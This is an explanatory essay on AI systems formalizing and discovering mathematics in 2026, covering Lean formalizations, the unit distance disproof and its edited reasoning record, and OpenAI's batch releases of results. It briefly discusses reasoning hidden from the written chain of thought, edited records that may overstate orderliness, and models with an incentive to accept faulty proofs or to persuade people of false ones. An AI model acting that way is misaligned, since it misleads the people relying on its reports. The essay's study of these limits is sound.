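More often the agents failed to share, and each proved its statement in isolation, with whatever small lemmas it needed. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The project needed 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library. Keeping the pieces separate prevented agents from losing track, but they repeated much of the work many times.

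The code is also hard to maintain. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Readers can't easily learn the reasons behind the code, because Anthropic removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, before publication. Buzzard's slower project aims to produce something people can read and reuse, and it adds its general parts to Mathlib as it finishes them.

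### A second run with a thousand agents

Anthropic introduced a new harness (the program that runs the agents) along with the platform, so The Next Web went further than the evidence when it concluded that the platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the platform's effect from that of better models in their own smaller projects.

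*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. One agent led the other 999. They had ordinary programming tools and a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. They took 28.7 hours, about a ninth as long as the first run, and their proof was a seventh as long. The team wrote a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast, so the extra agents can account for only part of the time saved.

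This platform evidently wasn't essential, at least for a newer model. But the second team had a head start. It began with a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved. Someone had already worked out how to divide the proof, a large part of what the August agents had to do themselves. Both teams also relied on a shared record outside any agent's window and on pieces that Lean could check one at a time.

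### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification lists them all. The proof that the list is complete fills about 15,000 pages, written by roughly 100 mathematicians who didn't always use the same definitions.

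*FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that formalized four major theorems from the classification of finite simple groups in about seven months. People supplied three sources, and the system found twelve more as it discovered what the proofs depended on. The longest chain of dependencies in the formalization had 458 links. In October, the company Axiom Math completed a formalization of the whole classification in 24 days, using dozens of agents directed by its engineers and mathematicians (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026).

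| Project | Time | Lines of Lean | What the agents started with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat, August | 11 days | 13 million | The goal, the literature and existing Lean libraries |
| Fermat, second run | 28.7 hours | about 1.9 million | 60 statements and 47 proved lemmas |
| FormaTheoria | about 7 months | 994,000 | Three sources |
| Axiom | 24 days | 43.1 million | A blueprint with 108 milestones |

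The table shows how much preparation some of the agents had. For *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave Axiom's agents a blueprint that drew on 139 papers and books. We can't tell from the table which system was best, because the models, the number of agents and the mathematics all differed.

Translation is a weak point. Lean can check a proof, but it can't check whether the translated statement means what the original author intended. If a translation drops a condition or alters a definition, Lean may accept it, and the mismatch may appear only when the result is needed in a later proof. In a small test by Nie and colleagues, the system translated 6 of 10 items correctly without review. It got 9 right when AI reviewers explained its mistakes, and all 10 after the reviewers' instructions were improved. The risk was smaller for Fermat's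 Last Theorem because its statement takes one line and a person can check it.

The classification also contained mistakes. Axiom's team found 34 places where the formal proof had to depart notably from the published one, not counting many misprints and missing conditions. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in a 1986 proof fails for one group, PSL₂(49). The repair required a new theorem, which Axiom proved with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, using a theory Solomon had developed in 1976.

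### Following a known route

Buzzard had no doubt that the August achievement was extraordinary, but he said it "adds nothing" to the mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct. The agents followed a published account of the proof by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor.

In terms of the olympiad experiment, the Fermat work was almost entirely execution. The olympiad models received a 25-word strategy, while the Fermat agents had one that filled books. The agents still had to find many small arguments themselves. One agent got stuck on a question about modular curves and got around it using an algebra theorem by John Milnor. Axiom's new theorem goes further, because no published argument filled the gap. But the team knew exactly what the theorem had to establish, and two of the leading experts on the classification helped.

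The Fermat agents could spend another day on a difficult lemma because Wiles and his successors had already shown that the route led to a proof. Agents working on an open conjecture would have no such assurance. They could build the same kind of graph, but one of the lemmas might be as hard as the conjecture itself. Gowers's complaint about GPT-5.6 Pro's reductions would apply here too.

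## The unit distance conjecture: what a long record of reasoning shows

Unlike the Fermat agents, the OpenAI model that worked on Erdős's unit distance problem had no known proof to follow, and the answer most experts expected was wrong. OpenAI published a long account of the model's reasoning, which includes many of its failed attempts.

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains that a finer grid can give more pairs. With spacing 1/5, each point away from the edge has 12 neighbors at distance 1, four along the axes and eight diagonally, because 3² + 4² = 5². With spacing 1/√65, each has 16, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7².

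The best grids give about n^(1 + C/log log n) unit-distance pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls toward 1 as n increases, because log log n keeps growing, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, a bound written as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. If he was right, then for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, every large enough set has fewer than n^1.01 unit distances. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, at about n^(4/3).

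In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ above zero, there are infinitely many values of n for which some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. The model didn't work out a value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* (2026) that δ = 0.014 works.

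The grid still seems to be better for any set small enough to draw. Understanding AI shows a pattern of 1,345 points, built in a similar way to the model's, with 5,916 unit distances, while a grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. If C is log 2, as in the model's own estimate, Sawin's exponent exceeds the grid's only when log log n passes about 49, which means n has around 10^21 digits.

### Why number fields help

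We can write a point (x, y) as the complex number x + yi. The Gaussian integers are those with integer x and y, and some ordinary primes factor among them, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1 and is one of the diagonal steps in the grid with spacing 1/5.

Each further prime of this kind adds another choice between two factors, which doubles the number of steps. The product 5 × 13 = 65 gives 16 steps, including 17 gives 32, and then including 29 gives 64. But each new prime is larger and requires a finer grid with more points. Each doubling therefore takes more additional points than the last, so the exponent falls toward 1.

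The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the whole numbers of larger number systems, called number fields, in which a single prime can split into many pairs of factors. Suppose a prime splits into f pairs, and each pair doubles the number of steps while multiplying the number of points by 1,000. This gives 2^f steps and n = 1,000^f points. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 neighbors at distance 1, however large f is. The number of points no longer has to grow by a larger factor for each doubling, so the number of pairs at distance 1 grows as about n^1.1, and the exponent stays above 1.

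The numbers in such a field need f complex coordinates instead of one, and they form a lattice in a high-dimensional space. The construction takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and plots only one coordinate of each. A step must have length 1 in the plotted coordinate and be short in the hidden ones, or it will carry most points out of the region. The model used CM fields, where complex conjugation, which turns i into −i, works the same way in every coordinate, so a number divided by its conjugate has length 1 in all of them.

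The proof also needs fields of higher and higher degree (that is, with more and more coordinates) in which the chosen primes keep splitting and the lattice doesn't become too sparse. Golod–Shafarevich theory, which number theorists know well, supplies them.

The last difficulty is that the factors are ideals, which may not correspond to actual numbers. Ideals fall into a limited number of classes, h, and dividing one ideal by another in the same class gives an actual number. With t primes there are 2^(tf) combinations of factors, so some class contains at least 2^(tf)/h of them. In these fields h is at most H^f for some fixed H, so enough steps remain if 2^t is larger than H.

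### Thirty-nine pages to the decisive idea

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* prints the prompt and the model's final answer word for word. An AI wrote the prompt, which asked for a complete proof or disproof and ruled out partial progress. The reasoning that led to the answer appears only in OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a summary of more than a hundred pages.

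The model began by looking for loopholes in the wording and trying simple constructions. In one, it took d steps of length 1 and used all 2^d possible sums as its points. Each point then has d neighbors, which gives only about n log n pairs at distance 1. The model also looked for a proof and found that the known methods give an upper bound no better than n^(4/3). On page 6 it observed that the best point sets can always have algebraic coordinates, possibly of enormous degree. This was an obstacle to proving the conjecture, but the model suggested it might also be a source of counterexamples.

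Two pages later the model had the main idea in rough form, which was to fix a small prime and let it split in fields of ever higher degree. For the prime 2 this seemed to give about n² unit distances, which the 1984 bound rules out. "That cannot be right," it wrote. It concluded that a hidden effect must cancel the gain, probably because the numbers corresponding to the factors could be enormous in some coordinates. It had no theorem to limit their size and moved on.

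From page 13 the model concentrated on units, which are whole numbers of the field whose inverses are also whole. Some fields have many units of length 1 in the plotted coordinate, and a rough count suggested that using them would beat Erdős's bound. But the construction needs many units that are also small in the hidden coordinates, and the model couldn't show that so many exist. It returned to this construction on pages 20, 23 and 34 and got stuck at much the same place each time.

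On page 28 the model returned to the fixed prime, calling it "a dangerous thought". It again raised the size of the numbers involved as a concern, estimated that the gain would be too small, and dropped the idea. Constructions from elliptic curves failed a few pages later because putting many of their points into one lattice requires a huge common denominator.

On page 39 the model wrote that size doesn't matter if each step is a number divided by its conjugate. In a CM field, a number and its conjugate have the same length in every coordinate, so their ratio has length 1 everywhere, and the only remaining difficulty is the denominator. A passage beginning "Suppose optimistically that" appears a few paragraphs later, and much of the eventual construction follows within three pages. The objection on page 8 did not apply to CM fields, although the model was using one as an example at the time.

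The 30 pages in between helped to a large extent. The model had worked out the high-dimensional region and its projection for the units, and it used both in the final proof. The trouble with the units had also shown that the hidden coordinates were the main obstacle, and the ratios remove that obstacle. Another possible problem, raised earlier, was that the lattice might be so stretched that the region held few points. On pages 41 and 42 the model resolved this by averaging over all positions of the region, since at least one position must do as well as the average.

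At that stage the model's reasoning still treated two ideals in the same class as insufficient, because their quotient might not have length 1. The final answer divides the quotient by its conjugate, reusing the trick from page 39, which makes the denominator larger.

The record also contains a lot of repetition. In the first 36 pages, the model considered at least five times whether placing separate copies of a configuration side by side would help, and rejected the idea each time because the average number of neighbors doesn't change. A person who understood this objection would hardly need to make it five times. Compaction may have removed the earlier rejections, or the rewriting may have merged passages from different parts of the work.

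### Why mathematicians missed it

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They give a shorter version of the proof and add individual comments, several of which suggest reasons why nobody found the construction in 80 years.

Sawin points to a misleading calculation. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to fix one CM field and let the region grow. Every field then gives the same bound as the grid, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of fields. The model also got this result, on pages 8 and 28, but returned to number fields anyway. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He considered letting the degree increase but found this "very scary", because such constructions are hard to keep track of and often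 fail.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thinks most of the human effort on the unit distance conjecture went into proving it. Timothy Gowers says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. By contrast, Arul Shankar found that a significant majority of the model's recorded thoughts were attempts to find a counterexample.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, in about the time they spent on the model's solution. Her claim is easy to make once the answer is known, and nobody can test it now. But it has some support, because Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got a weaker model, GPT-5.5, to disprove the conjecture with a small hint.

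Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient hint is k bits long and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hint could try all 2^k possibilities. There are about a thousand possible 10-bit hints and about a trillion 40-bit ones. For the unit distance conjecture, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. Another, which Sawin proposed, would be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full hint is fairly short, and much shorter than the one needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which nearly settled Erdős's related problem about distinct distances.

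The model therefore replaced a search that few people had seriously begun, so it did not compress 80 years of work on the same idea.

### Luck, recombination or understanding

Noga Alon, who often heard Erdős lecture on the unit distance problem, calls the solution an outstanding achievement. Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's most prestigious journal, without hesitation. He was also relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because he had first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture. He thought a proof would have required a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

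*A Discovery by Accident?*, an essay by vzocca, goes much further in crediting luck. It argues that every tool already existed, that only the combination was new, and that the model produced it by the same process that makes it invent false facts. According to the essay, the model couldn't tell a valid argument from one that merely read well, and nobody knows how many failed attempts OpenAI discarded.

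The claim about the tools is mostly right. Alon and colleagues trace the field towers and the argument about ideal classes to earlier papers, and list uses of similar towers in coding theory and sphere packing. They say that letting the degree grow is new to this problem. So the proof contains a new construction but no new theory, and in Bloom's view it introduces no powerful geometric tools. He gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof has taught us anything about discrete geometry.

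The claim about luck is weaker. After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of thinking time. According to Understanding AI, the internal model succeeded about half the time with the largest token budget, which wouldn't happen if success depended on a rare accident. The record also shows the model rejecting its own constructions when they contradicted the n^(4/3) bound. Vzocca's essay omits that an AI grading system judged the answer very likely correct before any person at OpenAI examined it.

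Some of the criticism still applies. OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and we can't infer from its success rate on this one how often it produced convincing but false proofs of the others. Wood warns that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. We also don't know whether one long attempt worked better than several short ones with the same total number of tokens, so we can't tell from the success rate how much the model gained from continuing.

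### What other people did with the idea

The proof soon became shorter. The model had used a large number of primes, so it had to balance their number carefully against the sparseness of the lattice. Sawin saw that high powers of a single prime are enough, and the companion paper uses the prime 101. The full argument now takes a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. This simple version gives a δ of only about 6 × 10^−38, but Sawin reached 0.014 by sharpening every step. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), posted in July on Terence Tao's blog What's new, is another attempt to explain the idea.

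The best evidence that the idea is useful elsewhere comes from the sum-product conjecture, which Erdős posed in the 1970s. It concerns how many different sums and products we can form from pairs of numbers in a finite set. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. According to the conjecture, at least one of the two counts for a large set must be nearly the square of the set's size.

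Smithsonian Magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues disproved it using similar techniques. *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) described the counterexamples, which are sets of real numbers, on May 31, eleven days after OpenAI's announcement. Bloom told New Scientist that he was surprised because he had already thought about the problem quite a bit. He said that once people know something might be possible, they are "willing to try a bit harder".

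By this test the model's proof contained a real idea. But people saw that the idea applied to the sum-product conjecture and used it to disprove that conjecture, so the disproof isn't evidence that the model understood the idea's wider use. Sawin tried to adapt the idea to the distinct distances problem and to unit distances in three dimensions, but found serious obstacles in both. In those problems each well-chosen prime contributes a factor only slightly above 1, compared with at least 2 in the original problem.

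### How much of the reasoning the record shows

Smithsonian Magazine notes that OpenAI didn't release the model's original output. The final answer is now public, but the raw chain of thought is not. Even the outside experts saw only an edited version, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Shankar's account of a model that ran quickly through many ideas and then worked methodically on the right one therefore describes the edited text. The editing could have made the work look more orderly than it was. It evidently left in some detours, but readers can't tell how many are missing or how long the model spent on each.

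Even an unedited record might be incomplete. Gowers saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explored ideas less efficiently than people do, but said that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each written step. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model can do that, an idea may first appear in the record well after the computation that produced it.

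Researchers can test which passages in a chain of thought matter instead of judging by how the passages read. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies which parts contribute to the answer on competition problems. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI could cut the original record at several points, let the model continue many times from each, and count how often it finishes the proof. If the success rate rose steadily between the passages summarized on pages 8 and 39, the failed attempts probably made progress toward the solution. If it jumped only at page 39, the model may just have kept searching until it noticed that the sizes cancel.

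## OpenAI's 2026 releases: open problems solved in hours

After the May counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, OpenAI published solutions to one open problem in July, ten in August and 372 in October. It also disclosed more about the resources this reasoning used, though mostly for problems its models had solved.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. In the 1970s several mathematicians independently conjectured that in any graph without a bridge, we can choose loops so that every edge lies on exactly two of them. A bridge is an edge whose removal would cut the graph in two, and no loop can cross one and get back. In a cube, the six faces give six loops, and each edge borders two faces. If we take five points and join each to all the others, we can't draw the graph on paper without edges crossing, so there are no faces to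 use. But the ten edges form a pentagon and a five-pointed star, and using each of these twice covers every edge twice.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the conjecture in just under an hour, with 64 subagents working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The proof is short, and it never needs more than eight loops, as Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports. (Several loops with no edge in common can count as one here. Otherwise a hundred triangles joined at a single point would already need two hundred.)

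Thomas Bloom called it "a very nice proof" that mathematicians could have found in the 1980s. He traced the main ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which covers every edge exactly four times. Their argument starts from a theorem that three sets of loops, A, B and C, are enough to cover every edge at least once. If we add sets together and keep only the edges that lie in an odd number of them, the result is again a set of loops. This gives seven sets:

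A, B, C, A+B, A+C, B+C, A+B+C

An edge only in A appears in A, A+B, A+C and A+B+C. An edge in both A and B appears in A, B, A+C and B+C, and an edge in all three appears in A, B, C and A+B+C. Every edge therefore appears four times, and reducing that to two took another 43 years.

Bloom suspects that the missing step was a small, counterintuitive twist. A mathematician may have tried the natural way of labelling the edges, found that the linear algebra failed, and given up because everyone expected failure. The AI, he writes, "does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations". If he is right, the model mostly searched further among known methods, and people could have done the same with more patience.

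OpenAI published the prompt, which told the model to work for at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up" and to assume that a complete proof exists. The model was not allowed to look up whether anyone had solved the problem. It also could not answer that the conjecture was open, explain why the problem is hard, or submit partial results or reductions to other unproven conjectures. Most of the agents were not told which approach currently looked best, so that they would explore independently. Others looked for flaws in each candidate proof using a list of typical errors, such as mistaking a closed path for a cycle.

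These instructions let the model assume, as an olympiad contestant can, that a solution existed, which happened to be true. A similar prompt for the unit distance conjecture would have had the model trying to prove a false statement, and a model that isn't allowed to give up has a strong incentive to accept a faulty proof. The checking agents were there to prevent it from accepting one.

The model needed only one of the eight hours, but that could amount to as much as 64 agent-hours of work. OpenAI did not report whether a single agent or an ordinary prompt would have been enough to find the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in the effort. He also thinks a reputation for difficulty can keep people away from a problem, which then stays open and looks even harder.

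Bloom expected models to solve more conjectures that need only existing theory, patience and belief, but he thought these were probably a small proportion of open problems. He also complained that OpenAI's paper did not mention the 1983 work and that companies report only their successes.

### Ten results for about $2,000

On August 1 OpenAI announced ten more results, from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. They include a non-sofic group (one that finite permutations can't approximate), a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about operator algebras, and a proof that a lattice problem related to post-quantum encryption is hard even to approximate. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per result, at the prices of its existing model Sol.

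The $2,000 covers only the search. People then used the same model to prepare the 249-page manuscript, and the model formalized the proofs in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that this work took one week of clock time, based on the repository's metadata, so checking the arguments may have taken far longer than finding them.

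OpenAI at first wrote that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade. In a revised version, which Human Progress quotes, OpenAI wrote only that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem".

Henry Yuen spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the ten, quantum parallel repetition. It concerns games in which two players cooperate against a referee. The referee sends each player a question, and the players, who can't communicate, win if their answers fit together. Suppose their best chance of winning is 90%. If the referee plays 100 copies of the game at once and the players treat each copy separately, their chance of winning them all is at most 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. They can sometimes do better by linking their answers across copies, because they see all their questions before they answer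 any. Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that the chance still falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

In the quantum version, the players share entangled particles, which let them coordinate in ways that ordinary players can't. Yuen proved in 2016 that their chance of winning every copy falls at least polynomially with the number of copies. If it fell as 1/√n for n copies, the referee would need about 10,000 copies to bring it below 1%. Astra proved that it falls exponentially. Even if each extra copy reduced the chance by only 1%, 459 copies would be enough.

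In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that the new proof starts where his own paper left off. It then gets past the limits of his strategy, using techniques that he thinks operator theorists and functional analysts probably know between them. One important step is the choice of a purification, which describes an uncertain quantum state as part of a larger state that is fully known. In OpenAI's summary of the reasoning, the model finds the right one through what Yuen calls a leap of intuition. The model added the step Yuen had been missing, but it used the result of his years of work on the problem rather than replacing that work.

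Yuen thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he didn't know why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. An hour of questions to ChatGPT did not help much, and neither did the manuscript, which explains the routine parts at length but introduces the crucial step deep in the text without comment.

### A better model or more time

A month before the announcement, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem, and it didn't make much progress. He doesn't say how long he let it work or how he prompted it, so OpenAI's later success may have come from more thinking or a better prompt as well as a better model. To separate these effects, someone would have to give both models the same problems with several different amounts of thinking.

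Levent Alpöge of Anthropic came closest to a control experiment. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Alpöge's report that Claude Fable solved five of the ten problems, including quantum parallel repetition, within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable and Astra found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's volume conjecture, so Fable was probably not repeating material from OpenAI's release.

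Gary Marcus cited this to argue that OpenAI had no control group. Thezvi, who was far more impressed by the results, agreed that the company should have tried Sol at a similar budget. The mathematician Elliot Glazer suspected that Astra was not a large improvement over Sol and that the release owed a lot to "a concerted elicitation effort".

Alpöge's test is biased in both directions. He used only problems that Astra had solved, so Astra scores ten out of ten by construction, and Fable gets no credit for any problem that it could solve and Astra couldn't. But the test also favors Fable, because he knew that all ten were worth a day's computing, while OpenAI had to find them among problems that went unsolved.

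On a hard problem, a better model and more time can have the same effect. Suppose each attempt costs $200, and an older model succeeds 1% of the time and a newer one 50%. A solution then costs $20,000 on average with the older model and $400 with the newer one. Anyone who gives each model a single attempt will probably see the older one fail and may conclude that it can't solve the problem, although it probably would with a hundred attempts. That conclusion would be right only if the older model's chance were practically zero. Yuen's one trial can't distinguish a small chance from practically none, but Fable's five solutions suggest that Astra wasn't necessary for at least half of the problems.

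OpenAI's work on the permanent of a matrix shows the same difficulty over a longer period. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly, but since the late 1970s mathematicians have conjectured that the permanent can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. In August Astra proved that one restricted type of calculation needs on the order of n⁴/log n steps to compute the permanent of an n by n matrix. An October result showed that writing the permanent as a determinant requires a matrix whose size grows at least as fast as n³. The best earlier bound was n².

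On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved the whole conjecture. OpenAI's lower bound, as given by Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, has the form

exp(c · (log n)^(5/4))

and Anthropic's has 4/3 in place of 5/4. Since n^k is the same as exp(k log n), any power of log n above the first eventually overtakes every polynomial. These results measure the size of a calculation in different ways, so they aren't successive records for one quantity. Still, OpenAI went from a polynomial bound to a superpolynomial one in under four months. During that time its models improved and it also attempted many more problems, so we can't say how much of the progress came from longer thinking.

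The August results settled one bet. In March 2025 Daniel Litt bet that AI would not be able to write a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* within five years, at a cost of up to $100,000 a paper. He conceded in August 2026, according to thezvi, although he thought no such paper had appeared yet.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

The October 6 release was much larger. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result took a single agent, whereas OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem took 10,000.

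The model therefore produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as settling special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

About 42% of the manuscripts come with a complete Lean certificate. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the totals as 300 formalized results and 719 manuscripts. Many of the 372 results have more than one manuscript, so the share of results with a certificate could be higher. As of October 10, nobody had confirmed for the release as a whole that the formal statements match the original problems.

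By October 8, OpenAI had removed three papers because of a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Two days later, Leech and colleagues counted 3 withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones, which they consider normal for frontier research. Three withdrawals among more than 700 papers is a low rate, but readers had had only four days to find errors, and more than three dozen mathematicians had described the release in words such as "overwhelming".

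The average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result doesn't show how long a typical result took. If 371 results had taken one hour each and the last had taken 745 hours, the average would still be three hours.

This matters for the most famous of the October results, which concerns the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Their real parts lie between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts them all at exactly 1/2. Until October, nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width within that range. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either.

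The number of primes up to x therefore differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, that allows an error of about 10^21, compared with about 10^12 under the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis in November has since superseded this result.

OpenAI says that the zero-free strip did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result required much more than three hours of computing. It is therefore not good evidence of what a model can do in three hours.

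### What the average leaves out

The three-hour average covers only the problems the model solved, so we can't infer from it what would have happened if the model had spent longer on the other 3,600 or so.

Suppose the model works on each problem until it succeeds or reaches a limit of six hours. In one scenario, every problem is within reach, and each hour brings a 1.6% chance of solving it. The model then solves about 9% of the problems, and the successful attempts take about three hours on average. In another scenario, the model solves the same 9% in the same times, but all the remaining problems need an idea that it will never have. OpenAI would have published the same figures in both cases, yet more time would have very different effects:

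| Limit per problem | Solved if every problem is within reach | Solved if the rest need an idea the model lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 9% | 9% |
| 12 hours | 18% | 9% |
| 60 hours | 62% | 9% |

The failures probably varied. Some may have been a few hours from a solution, and others may have been hopeless.

A success rate at several budgets would narrow this down. In its October statement, OpenAI says it released ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used and statistics on the number of problems attempted, but none of these is a success rate by budget. The closest is OpenAI's rerun of the unit distance problem at different budgets, which covers only one problem that the model had already solved.

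OpenAI could run a better test fairly cheaply by picking 100 of the failed problems at random and giving each one 30 hours. This would cost very roughly $100,000 to $1 million, based on the conversion used by Leech and his co-authors. Noam Brown has said that OpenAI tried other major problems without success in August, but that it did not spend much on each and could push the thinking much further.

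Counting the failures also raises the cost of each solution. *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a blog post by the number theorist Frank Calegari, repeats a rumor that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get its ten August solutions. Calegari couldn't vouch for the source but found the number plausible. If each problem cost $200, the total was $100,000, or $10,000 per solution instead of $200. The cost would be higher if failed attempts ran longer than successful ones, as they did on Project Euler.

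| Release | Results | Problems tried | Thinking per published result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | 1 | Unknown | Just under an hour with 64 subagents |
| August | 10 | About 500, by rumor | About $200 in tokens |
| October | 372 | About 4,000 | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro, very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

The reported success rate rose from 2% in August to 9% in October, while the cost of a successful attempt stayed in the same range. This would suggest a better model rather than longer thinking if the two rates were comparable, but they may not be. OpenAI described the August results as a selection, so it may have held others back, and we don't know whether the October problems were equally hard. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from another OpenAI announcement before October. Since the rate varied between 2% and 45% within months, it probably depends heavily on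 who chooses the problems and what counts as a solution.

Outsiders chose the ten problems in February's First Proof challenge, so everyone could count the failures. Even there, OpenAI used human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts for some problems, and it admitted that its process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

A problem's fame seems to be a poor guide to whether a model can solve it. According to Leech and colleagues, the October results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list ranked by AI systems. That is 18% of the list, twice the rate for all the problems OpenAI tried. Part of the explanation may be that few people have seriously tried some open problems. One mathematician whom thezvi quotes finds AI results astonishing in other people's fields, but in his own he sees that the AI has beaten "dan", the only person who seriously tried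 the problem in the last decade.

### Records for elliptic curves

People did keep adding effort to the search for elliptic curves of high rank. In August, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced a curve of rank at least 30 and then one of rank at least 31. Others, with the help of AI, have since found thousands of curves at these ranks, but the enormous search has turned up only three of rank at least 32.

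The search has produced one modest advance in method. For decades, mathematicians knew of only one surface, found by Noam Elkies, that they could slice to get curves of very high rank. Starting in August, Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, found several more that work about as well, according to Quanta Magazine. These give searchers new places to apply the same technique.

Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three record curves, half-expected a new record every week after the August announcements. He thought someone might be using them to advertise an unpublished method for reaching any rank. When the records stopped, he took it as a sign that nobody has such a method. His collaborator Blair Butler thinks that deciding whether ranks have an upper limit will take "some kind of genuine new idea".

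Most of this effort went into checking curves, so it is better evidence about the limits of search than about the limits of long reasoning. But even three hundred more hours might achieve nothing on the open question about ranks.

### Known methods and new constructions

Much of what the models produced in these months combines existing methods, which is how Howlett describes the cycle double cover proof. The paper on the zero-free strip contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one reader's verdict on its originality as "nothing much". Calegari, however, called the result an intermediate one that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

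In other cases the model departed from the usual approach. Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The question stayed open for fractions because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by a formula of the required type. The October proof does not require such a definition.

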